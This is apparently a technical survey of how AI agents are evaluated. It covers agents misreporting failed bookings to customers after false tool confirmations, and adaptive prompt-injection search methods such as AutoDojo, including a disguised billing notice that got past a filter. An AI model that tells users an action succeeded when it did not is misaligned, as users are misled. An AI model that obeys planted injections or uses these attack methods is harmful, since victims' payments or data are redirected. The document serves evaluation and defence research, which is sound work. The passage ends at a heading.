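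An agent's training can also give it evidence that a value is false, which SSCBench doesn't count. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon such knowledge, using an override rate. They asked 14 models questions without tools, then gave them false tool replies to the questions they had answered correctly. With plausible false search results, the models switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time on average. Some deference is reasonable, since a model's knowledge of current events goes out of date. But several models also accepted the false claim that Albert II was the first animal to orbit the Earth, although all 14 had correctly named Laika without tools.

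Yang and colleagues also found signs that some agents notice the conflict. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from a code executor, their reasoning mentioned a problem with it in 87.9% to 96.0% of runs. This is more direct evidence that a model disregarded a contradiction than the timing of a tool reply is.

### The suppressed write

WriteEffect best shows the difference between adopting a fault and ignoring evidence. Agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through. In 17 of those runs, they had seen the unchanged reservation before first relying on the false confirmation. In 27 they saw it only afterwards, and in the other 57 they never saw it.

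He and colleagues don't give the adoption rate for all runs with timely evidence, but it follows from their published percentages. Converted back into numbers of runs, these are:

| Model | Timely | Late | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 27 |
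| Total | 57 | 27 | 57 | 141 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs (about 72%). They adopted it in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence (about 30%) and in all 84 of the other runs. Most of the agents that adopted the fault therefore had no evidence of it when they spoke, so it would be badly wrong to report that 72% of agents ignored a failed update.

The test also does not establish that timely evidence reduced adoption from 100% to 30%. The agents chose whether to reread the reservation, and an agent that does so before replying is probably more careful in other ways too. In addition, two models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied 54 of the 57 runs with timely evidence. Luna adopted the fault in one of its 29 runs, and Flash in 13 or 14 of its 25. The 30% is therefore mostly an average of two very different models and provides almost no information about the other three.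 DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs, but it never saw the unchanged reservation, so how it would have responded to that evidence is unknown.

He and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, but they also ran two experiments that changed the conditions directly. In the first, they removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Across 115 matched runs with four of the models, this reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 to none and raised the number in which the agent adopted the fault from 76 to 115. A small change to the interface can therefore determine whether a test measures how agents handle evidence or only whether they look for it. The experiment shows that the cue affected adoption, but not exactly how, since a prompt to check the record might also make an agent more suspicious in general.

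The second experiment altered the reservation record to agree with the false confirmation, so that rereading it would reveal nothing wrong. The two DeepSeek models went from adopting the false confirmation in 47 of 56 runs to adopting it in all 56. This is better evidence that the contradiction itself sometimes stops an agent. The effect may look small partly because V4 Pro hardly ever reread the record.

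In τ-bench, rereading the database shows whether a write succeeded, because successful changes appear immediately. On many real services, updates take time to spread between servers, so one early reading that shows no change is not enough to establish that the write failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns that an agent that checks too soon may retry unnecessarily. In the airline example, that could mean charging the customer twice. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, dealt with such delays on a live file service by checking its state every three seconds for up to 30 seconds.

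### Can a language model do the judging?

Reconstructing these events by hand takes a lot of work. For SSCBench, three people independently reviewed 120 faulted runs, and a fourth resolved their disagreements. In 86 runs, all three reviewers identified a step where the agent first relied on the false value, and they chose the same step in 84 of them. An automated judge would take much less work, but existing ones often identify the wrong step.

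He and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts and asked it where the agent first relied on the fault. It found the exact step in 34% of the runs where the agent had relied on it. When they also told the model what the fault was and what would refute it, it found the step in 49%. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, found it in 51% with similar information. Both also raised many false alarms. When the agent had not relied on the fault, the better-informed language model still flagged 16 of the 20 runs it gave a verdict on, and AgentRx flagged 16 of 30. They often detected the fault without recognising that the agent had avoided it.

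AgentRx's errors also depended on the timing of the evidence. It detected 93% of adoptions with timely evidence and 90% of those with late evidence, but only 9% of those with none. At those rates, it would find about 16 of the 17 adoptions with timely evidence in the suppressed-write test, 24 of the 27 with late evidence and 5 of the 57 with none. Agents would then seem to have had timely evidence in 35% of adoptions, when the true figure is 17%.

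Automated judges agree more when the question is simpler. Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort 216 runs by kind of behaviour, such as repeated retries or drifting from the task. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the judges compared the agent's final answer with a known correct answer and sorted the runs into correct, fabricated and honest failure, kappa rose to 0.91. A tester can therefore trust an automated judge more on whether an answer was wrong than on when or why the agent went wrong.

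Newer models still often miss the first decisive mistake in a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on this task. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and found the mistake in 52.4% of them. Opus 4.8 did best on the long transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, and found it in 39.3%. *FALAT* (2026), a method designed for this task, reached 46.0% on the same benchmark's short transcripts and 29.1% on its long ones.

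High scores on fault-injection tests can be misleading. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a benchmark in which injecting an error also made the agent's written reasoning stop at that step. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels found the error in at least 99.7% of runs, but they had learned to depend on where the reasoning ended. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of untrained judges fell by at most nine.

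### Other limits of fault-injection tests

SSCBench tests a model only on tasks it has already solved without a fault. This makes sense because failure on a task the agent can't do anyway reveals little about the effect of a fault. But it means the results describe the tasks that agents find easier. For ItemOption, each model qualified for only 18 to 22 of the 30 cases, and not always the same ones. He et al. repeated the analysis using only cases that all the models had solved, and the differences in timing remained.

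A single clean success is also weak evidence that an agent can do a task reliably. On the travel tasks in *ReliabilityBench*, a ReAct agent with no injected faults passed 87.5% of runs, but it passed both of two attempts only 75% of the time. After one success, it would therefore fail a second attempt about one time in seven. Such failures could seriously inflate a plain failure rate. They matter less for SSCBench, which counts a run only if the agent relies on the particular false value.

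Most tests also inject one fault at a time, as *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) does when testing agents that manage computer clusters. With a single fault, the tester knows what caused the change in behaviour. But real faults can coincide, and a second fault can remove the evidence of the first. If the airline's tool suppresses an update and a cache then returns a false record of the new flight, an agent that rereads the reservation will find what looks like confirmation. A tester who combines faults must therefore check again that the agent can discover the truth.

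Yang and colleagues combined two faults by giving agents a false fact and then a false result for the calculation that used it. Average accuracy fell from over 98% to between 19.8% and 26.2%. Without matching runs for each fault alone, this drop doesn't show that the combination was worse than the two separate effects would suggest.

Finally, hand-made faults may differ from real ones. Engineers have long tried to limit this problem by basing injected faults on real events. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists this among the principles of chaos engineering, and Iannillo and colleagues' fault mix follows the same idea. Testers cannot always wait for real faults, because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce in a live system, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

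Xu and Gao found some evidence that the difference matters when they compared injected errors with mistakes that agents had made on their own. A simple classifier that read one step at a time located 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two sets covered different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap, but a judge that works well on injected errors may not work on natural ones.

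Silent write failures also happen when no one injects them. Orzechowski and colleagues found that a requested file copy was not in place by the deadline in 23 of 56 runs without an injected fault. Some agents had given a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but did nothing. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents with outdated experience of a tool. When an agent first wrote data in the old way, 183 of 184 runs failed if it did not read the data back, and 94 of 97 succeeded if it did. Agents chose whether to read back, so this comparison cannot establish that doing so caused the successes, but it suggests that SSCBench's suppressed write tests a skill that agents need in practice.

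### What to report

A report of a fault-injection test should state how many runs received the fault and what evidence the agent could have seen to refute it. For each model, it should give the number of runs in which that evidence arrived in time, arrived late or never appeared, and the adoption rate in each group. If a group is empty, the test cannot support any claim about how that model behaves in that case.

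The report should also describe any cue that encouraged agents to check their work, which tasks the tester excluded, and where the faults came from. If a language model judged the runs, it should also give the judge's error rate for each group as well as overall.

Any claim about recovery should distinguish between avoiding a mistake, correcting it later and repairing the damage. In the suppressed-write test, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had stopped endorsing the false confirmation by the end of the run. Of the 17 that adopted the false confirmation despite timely evidence, 14 still endorsed it at the end. An agent can correct its statement without repairing the booking, so the tester must also check whether the customer ended up on the Tuesday flight.

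## What makes an adversarial evaluation adaptive

An adaptive evaluation revises its attacks in response to the tested agent or its defence. It imitates a human attacker, who can adjust to the agent in a way a broken tool can't. For example, a person who can write in the remarks field of an airline reservation can wait to see whether a travel certificate arrives and, if none does, write something else.

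Testers adapt their attacks because a failure that is rare among random inputs can still be easy to find by searching. If only one wording in 10,000 works on an agent, a tester who picks wordings at random will need 10,000 tries on average to see one failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018), which predates agents built on language models, made an early case for searching for an agent's failures instead of sampling inputs at random.

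The attacker's $k$-th attempt has the general form

$$x_k = A\big(d,\ (x_1, f_1),\ \dots,\ (x_{k-1}, f_{k-1})\big), \qquad k \le B$$

where $x_k$ is the text the attacker plants, $f$ is the feedback from each earlier attempt, $d$ is what the attacker knew beforehand, $B$ is the query budget and $A$ is the attacker's method. A static attack ignores every $f$. Two evaluations can both be adaptive and still differ greatly in $f$, $d$ and $B$, so an attack success rate (ASR) means little without them.

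### What the attacker sees, knows and can spend

| What the attacker sees after an attempt | What it can do next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plant the text it had already prepared |
| Whether the attack succeeded | Keep the wordings that work |
| The agent's replies and tool calls | Work out why an attempt failed |
| The model's weights | Calculate which changes make the desired output more likely |

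Researchers call an attacker with access to the model's weights white-box and one who can only query the agent black-box. White-box search methods don't always find better attacks, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared one method of each kind on 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. The white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to place around the attacker's instruction. The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has one language model write variants of the attack and another score the agent's response to each from 1 to 10. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP reached an attack success rate of 45.2% and GCG reached 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues attribute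 the gap to GCG being unstable when run with a reasonable amount of compute.

Extra feedback can even lower an attacker's ASR. Ma and colleagues attacked an agent protected by PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool outputs. Their attacker reached an ASR of 28.0% when it received only how often each text had worked. When it also received the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, the ASR fell to 23.4%, largely because the attacker started writing texts that passed the filter but no longer influenced the agent. The drop reflects a weakness in this search, so it is not a reason for defenders to publish their scores.

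More information about the target did help a different search. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which 16 language-model agents search for injections together. When the agents could read the target's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts fell from 73% to 61%. For three other Gemini models, the share fell by two to eight percentage points.

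Researchers also make different assumptions about what the attacker knows beforehand. Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the broad types of defence in use, but not which one the agent has. Hofer and colleagues' attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tools. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Milad Nasr and colleagues go further and give attackers full knowledge of the defence.

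The attacker may or may not know what the user will ask for. For example, someone who puts an attack in a reservation's remarks field can't be sure whether the customer will want a new flight or a refund. Hofer and colleagues therefore tested both attacks written for one known task and attacks meant to work across many tasks. The general attacks did at least as well.

Query budgets are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Kurakin and colleagues allow 320 attempts per scenario, 20 for each of the 16 agents. Ma and colleagues allow six iterations, each of which tries one text on all the user requests that lead the agent to read it. AgentDojo's banking environment has 16 user tasks, so six iterations there can take up to 96 runs.

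An attack budget may also not count work done before the evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues' agents started with a database of attack strategies built from repeated runs against an older Gemini model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target resisted 73% of the time when the attackers had the database and 91% when they started without it. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the database made little difference, and resistance was 34% with it and 35% without it.

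### Four ways an attack can change

Within a conversation, an attacker can respond to a refusal with a new argument while the old one is still in the agent's context. This is common when the attacker is the user. An attacker who instead plants text in a reservation usually can't reply to the agent.

An attacker that adapts across attempts starts each new attempt against a fresh agent and uses what happened in the last one. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an attacking model 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier replies, but the defending model keeps no memory of them. The rounds are therefore separate attempts with feedback, although the benchmark's subtitle calls it "multi-turn".

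An attacker can also start a new search for each defence. A transfer attack is instead developed against one defence and replayed against another, so it is static for the second, however much searching went into it. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so a low success rate in a transfer test may just mean that the attack suited a different target.

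Finally, a benchmark's maintainers can add new attacks in a new edition. CAISI extended AgentDojo with attacker goals such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. New cases broaden a test, but the new edition is still static if every agent faces the same fixed texts.

### How AutoDojo searches

Most automated attackers repeat the same loop. They propose a text, try it on the agent, score the outcome, keep the best texts so far and revise one of them. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, AutoDojo, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the writer:

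1. The tester chooses a place where an attacker could write, such as a bill or a hotel review, and an attacker's goal, such as a payment to a different account.
2. AutoDojo tries existing attacks on the defended agent and ranks them on a leaderboard. These seeds are AgentDojo's stock template and texts from two earlier methods. TopicAttack imitates a conversation that drifts towards the attacker's goal, and RLHammer trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning.
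3. Gemini reads the top five entries and their scores. It writes a diagnosis of why some worked better than others and which type of defence is probably present.
4. Gemini writes one new text by revising a leading entry, combining two, or trying a new strategy. If recent revisions have stopped helping, the software makes it change strategy.
5. The software plants the text and runs the agent on each user request that leads it to read that text.
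6. The text and its score go on the leaderboard. After six iterations, AutoDojo returns the best text that Gemini wrote.

To score a text $x$, AutoDojo counts the user requests on which it works. If $n$ requests lead the agent to read the text, the score is

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j(x)$$

where $A_j(x)$ is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal while handling request $j$, and 0 otherwise. A real attacker could observe this number, because someone who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive without knowing how many attempts failed. The count also tells the search more than a single yes or no would, since one success may be luck.

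The defence is on throughout the search, so the attacks come to fit it even though the attacker never learns which defence it is facing.

### What AutoDojo found

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using 389 attacked cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. They left out the workspace environment because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal, which would have given the search little to learn from. The static attack was AgentDojo's stock template. For GPT-4o-mini, the results in per cent were:

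| Defence | How it works | Clean utility | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each tool output | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | Marks where tool outputs begin and end | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| PIGuard | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
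| ProtectAI | Classifier removes suspicious sentences | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Language model deletes injected instructions | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| Progent | Rules limit the agent's tool calls | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | Compares tool calls with a plan based on the user's request | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | Checks where each argument of a tool call came from | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
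| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that came from untrusted data | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The static test made three filters, PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter, look much safer than they were. Ma and colleagues traced one attack on PIGuard in which the planted text looked like an ordinary billing notice with a new payee. It contained no sentence that read as a command, so the filter let it through and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL and ROPE are harder to beat by rewording because they check where a value came from, and an attacker's account number still comes from untrusted data however the text is worded. But CaMeL also cut clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%.

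The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one. In the table, this happened with no defence and with Spotlighting, PromptGuard, Progent and ROPE. Across all 50 combinations of defence and model, AutoDojo had a higher ASR than the static attack in 33, a lower one in 13 and the same in four. An adaptive attacker could always reuse the static text, but AutoDojo is not allowed to, because Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what newly written attacks add. Blunt commands work well on agents with weak defences or none, and subtler texts can work less well on them.

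A real attacker can use whichever text works better on each target, so the higher of the two attack success rates is the safer estimate of an agent's weakness. Even that may be too low, because Progent and DRIFT both rely on a second language model, and Ma and colleagues saved money by using a cheaper one during the search than in the final test. The attacks were therefore never adapted to the defences as tested.

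Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, a larger iteration budget raised the ASR only modestly, from 26.0% after two iterations to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Nearly all of the gain after the sixth iteration came from the travel environment, so the search had not finished in that environment.

A low ASR can also come from the model alone. With no defence, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases and AutoDojo succeeded in 1.8%, so almost any defence would look effective on this model. Ma and colleagues ran each comparison once, reported no confidence intervals, and treated only large gaps as findings.

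Results for one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Progent reduced GPT-4o-mini's clean utility by only 3.5 percentage points in AgentDojo, but in AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it reduced clean utility from 46.7% to 6.7%.

### Loosely specified requests

Attacks work better when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one stated in the request. A param-open request gives the action but leaves the agent to find some details elsewhere, such as paying the bill in a named file. An action-open request leaves the agent to find out what action to take, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

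With no defence, the static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of param-open cases and 87.5% of action-open cases. PIGuard reduced all three figures to zero, but under AutoDojo they rose to 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% with PIGuard still in place. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a list says, an attacker can add an item that doesn't look like an attack.

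The action-open figure is based on only 24 cases from four user tasks. In AgentDyn, which has 114 such cases, the coding and shopping environments show broadly the same pattern, but the everyday-assistant environment doesn't, apparently because agents there read the same untrusted content whatever the user asks for.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group for the three models in the main comparison. There was at least one exception outside that comparison, where AutoDojo got past Progent in 5 of the 24 action-open cases (21%) with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

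### New attacks on a familiar model

People, rather than software, can run the search for attacks. CAISI did this to test the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor did. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had a success rate of 11%, and the strongest new one had a success rate of 81%.

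The new attacks worked on held-out tasks, so their success was not limited to the requests their writers had practised on. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the writers had not used. The rise may have occurred because the new attacks exploited weaknesses peculiar to this model, or because they were better attacks in general. CAISI would have had to try them on other models to find out.

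Jain and colleagues' benchmark has a similar ambiguity. The ASR was between 0% and 1% on the attacker's first try, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds. The scenarios, models and scoring stayed the same, so the extra rounds must explain the difference, but they gave the attacker both feedback and more chances. An attack with a 1% chance of success per round, repeated 15 times without learning anything, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. A first-round rate of zero does not rule this out, because each of the three defending models took part in 315 runs, and no successes in 315 tries is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. A control with 15 tries and no feedback would show how much adaptation contributed.

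### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which faced an automated adaptive attacker in coding environments. The formula's predictions start from the reported rate for one attempt:

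| Attempts | Predicted ASR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The shortfall at 100 attempts is what one would expect if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The easy ones fall early, and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. If scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then

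$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The ASR would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after 100, almost exactly as reported. This split is only an illustration, because the three figures would be nearly the same if attacks in some of the other scenarios succeeded once in 10,000 attempts. The figures do show that 4.7% is a poor description of any single scenario, and that a developer would learn more from a list of the scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

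Repeating attacks 25 times raised CAISI's average ASR from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, and even a 10% chance would give 93%. Some cases must therefore have been very resistant. ASR varied widely across CAISI's five attacker goals. It was high for running a malicious script and low for a long sequence that stole files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The average doesn't show that the script goal was both easy to achieve and dangerous.

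Models with similar average ASRs can also have different weak points. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall ASR of 8.3% and GPT-5.4 had 11.1%, but on one scenario attacks succeeded against Opus 60% of the time and against GPT-5.4 7% of the time. These rates are rough because each model had just 15 runs per scenario, but their 95% confidence intervals (36–80% and 1–30%) do not overlap.

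The independence assumption can fail in the other direction too, because an attacker that learns should do better on later attempts. Kurakin and colleagues tested newer models than Opus 4.5, though with their own scenarios and without the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. These figures come from their strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon:

| Defending model | ASR within 150 attempts | ASR within 320 attempts |
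|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

If every attempt on Gemini 4 Argon had the same chance of success, a 13% success rate within 150 attempts would imply about 26% within 320. The actual rate was 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be chance, but we would expect a difference like this if attackers share notes and improve. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives 90%, which matches the result. In that case, the effect of learning may be offset by differences in difficulty between scenarios.

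The attackers in this experiment tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to measure whether a model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. The attack success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those for theft or fraud, which a model may refuse because the action itself looks wrong.

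### When a search finds nothing

If a capable attacker searches hard and fails, that suggests the agent is robust, but how strongly depends on whether the search could have succeeded.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) trained models to behave the same with an injection as without it. On AgentDojo's static attacks, this reduced the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The paper also tried an adaptive attack with PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at exactly zero throughout training.

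This kind of training compares the rewards of a group of attempts and makes the better ones more likely, so the attacking model learns nothing when every reward is zero. In this case, PISmith was closer to a series of untrained guesses than to an adaptive attack. Dhouib and colleagues rightly claim robustness only against static attacks.

Testers can check for this problem by running the search on an undefended agent first. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeed against the undefended Gemma model about 40% of the time, so if an optimiser earned no reward against that model, the fault would lie with the optimiser. Testers can also give partial credit, so that near misses score higher than complete failures. Kurakin and colleagues award an attempt 0.4 points if the agent calls the right tool, and up to 0.6 more for correct arguments, although only a nearly perfect score counts as a successful attack.

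Even a search that works properly may be too weak to find a model's vulnerabilities. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attackers based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash each made up to 150 attempts on Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios and never succeeded. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself with the same budget, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

Narisetty and colleagues report another failed attack, this time on Progent, which reduced the average ASR from 25.8% to 4.2% on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. Their handwritten adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. Progent enforces its rules outside the model, which gives some reason to expect it to resist rewording, and AutoDojo's results are consistent with this. But Narisetty and colleagues used one attack template and one weak model, and they say that the result does not establish robustness. A failed search supports a claim about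 attackers of similar strength with a similar budget, provided the tester has shown that the search can succeed elsewhere.

### Human and automated attackers

Developers can easily rerun an automated attacker whenever they change a defence, and two laboratories can run the same one. Human attackers are harder to standardise, but human-written attacks produced the largest rise in success rate in CAISI's tests.

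An automated attacker's effectiveness depends on the model it uses. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models wrote more effective injections, but that models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. These refusals lower the measured attack success rate (ASR) without making the target safer. When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, the ASR against GPT-5 itself was only about 5%.

Attacks improve unevenly as attackers get stronger. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance was 76%, 77% and 73% against three Flash attackers, listed in order of the attackers' release, and 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's agents consulted the shared leaderboard more often and were better at making the attacker's tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

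The agents also benefited from remembering what had worked in earlier scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance was 35% when Argon's agents started with no stored strategies, but fell to 5% when they could add each successful strategy to the database as they went. A test that clears the attacker's memory between scenarios can therefore greatly understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the successful attacks from three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct ones as the best model found alone. Some of this gain would come from making three times as many attempts, but the result suggests that testers should not rely on a single attacker.

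Kurakin and colleagues argue that human attackers may be succeeding less and less against the strongest models. They cite attacks from a public competition, which now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transfer attacks, written for other targets, so this rate doesn't measure how well the same people would do if they could study a new model and try again. A fair comparison of people and software would give both the same targets, feedback and number of attempts, but Kurakin and colleagues' experiment had no human attackers.

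## What it means to be overfitted to known attacks

Adaptive attacks often succeed against defences that stop static ones, and researchers commonly blame overfitting. *PromptSleuth* (2025), for example, argues that defences built on narrow sets of attacks "overfit to known patterns" and break on new ones. That may be true of many defences, but a new attack can also succeed because it is stronger.

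### From ordinary overfitting to attacks

In ordinary machine learning, an overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold for other examples. A spam filter might learn that any message containing one company's name is spam, because that company sent most of the spam in its training data. To check for this, the developer sets some emails aside at random, trains the filter on the rest, and compares its error rates on the two sets. Because the split is random, the two sets are equally hard on average, so a much higher error rate on the unseen emails is due to overfitting.

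This check doesn't work well for prompt injection. A random split reveals little if the attacks are all alike. The 629 cases in AgentDojo's main comparison share one template, so a filter that had memorised a phrase from half of them would stop the other half too. In addition, a real attacker looks for something the defence misses instead of drawing attacks from the developer's collection, so new attacks can differ from the old ones in strength as well as familiarity.

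Developers who train models to resist attacks still hope the models will generalise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, describes their premise that, as in other areas of machine learning, training on a diverse set of attacks should protect against unseen ones.

A defence is overfitted to known attacks if it protects better against the attacks used to build or choose it than against new attacks of comparable strength. A developer can overfit a defence without training anything, for example by trying ten filters and keeping the one with the best AgentDojo score.

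### Four levels of novelty

An attack can be new in several ways, and a defence may cope with one and fail on another. In the airline example, where the attacker writes in a reservation's remarks field, the levels look like this:

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The words, but not the approach | The attacker paraphrases a demand for a travel certificate |
| New strategy | How the text gets the agent to act | The certificate appears as an unfinished item in the airline's own workflow |
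| New search method | The procedure that finds the attacks | Software that evolves texts replaces a person who writes them |
| New environment | The tools, tasks and data | The agent books hotels instead of flights |

Rewording a test case can change how hard it is. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) used language models to rewrite 100 transcripts of unsafe agent behaviour to make the danger less obvious without removing it. They then asked six models, including some that had helped to write or check the new versions, to classify these and 100 safe transcripts as safe or unsafe. When technical jargon hid the danger, GPT-4o's F1 score, which reflects both missed dangers and false alarms, fell from 49.1 to 31.5. Zhang and Zhu had not tuned GPT-4o on the original transcripts, so the fall shows that the rewritten cases were harder for it, not that it had overfitted. Rewrites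 that added false urgency or appeals to authority instead raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 score from 77.5 to 86.0.

It isn't always clear when a rewording becomes a new strategy. In their paper on reasoning-enabled task alignment, He and colleagues point out that two attacks can be worded alike but work differently, or be worded differently but work the same way. They therefore have a language model describe how each attack works, and turn the description into a vector $x$. To find out how much of a new attack is familiar, they solve

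$$\min_{z}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Vz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The columns of $V$ represent strategies learned from earlier attacks, and $z$ gives each one's weight in the new attack. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which leaves most of them at zero. A language model then reads descriptions of the strategies with the largest weights and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the new attack. A low rating suggests that the attack uses a new strategy. The rating depends heavily on the language model's judgement, but it at least gives testers a way to check whether an attack is new.

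Each search method tends to favour certain kinds of attack. A method that rewards only success, for example, may keep producing variations on the first text that works. A defence could therefore resist everything one method finds and still fail against attacks found by another.

A defence can fail against known attacks in a new environment. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every static attack in the three AgentDojo environments that Ma and colleagues used. In AgentDyn, it also stopped every static attack in the coding and shopping environments, but 18.5% succeeded in the everyday-assistant environment. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, recommends testing every defence on several benchmarks with varied tasks, attacks and text lengths.

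These levels leave out changes in the attacker's goal. *LocalAlign* (2026) treats new forms of the injected command and new goals as separate problems, and emphasizes goals close to what the agent should do anyway. A defence that blocks a payment to a stranger might miss a payment to the right person for the wrong amount. Testers should therefore report whether the goals, as well as the attacks, were new.

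### Comparing with an undefended agent

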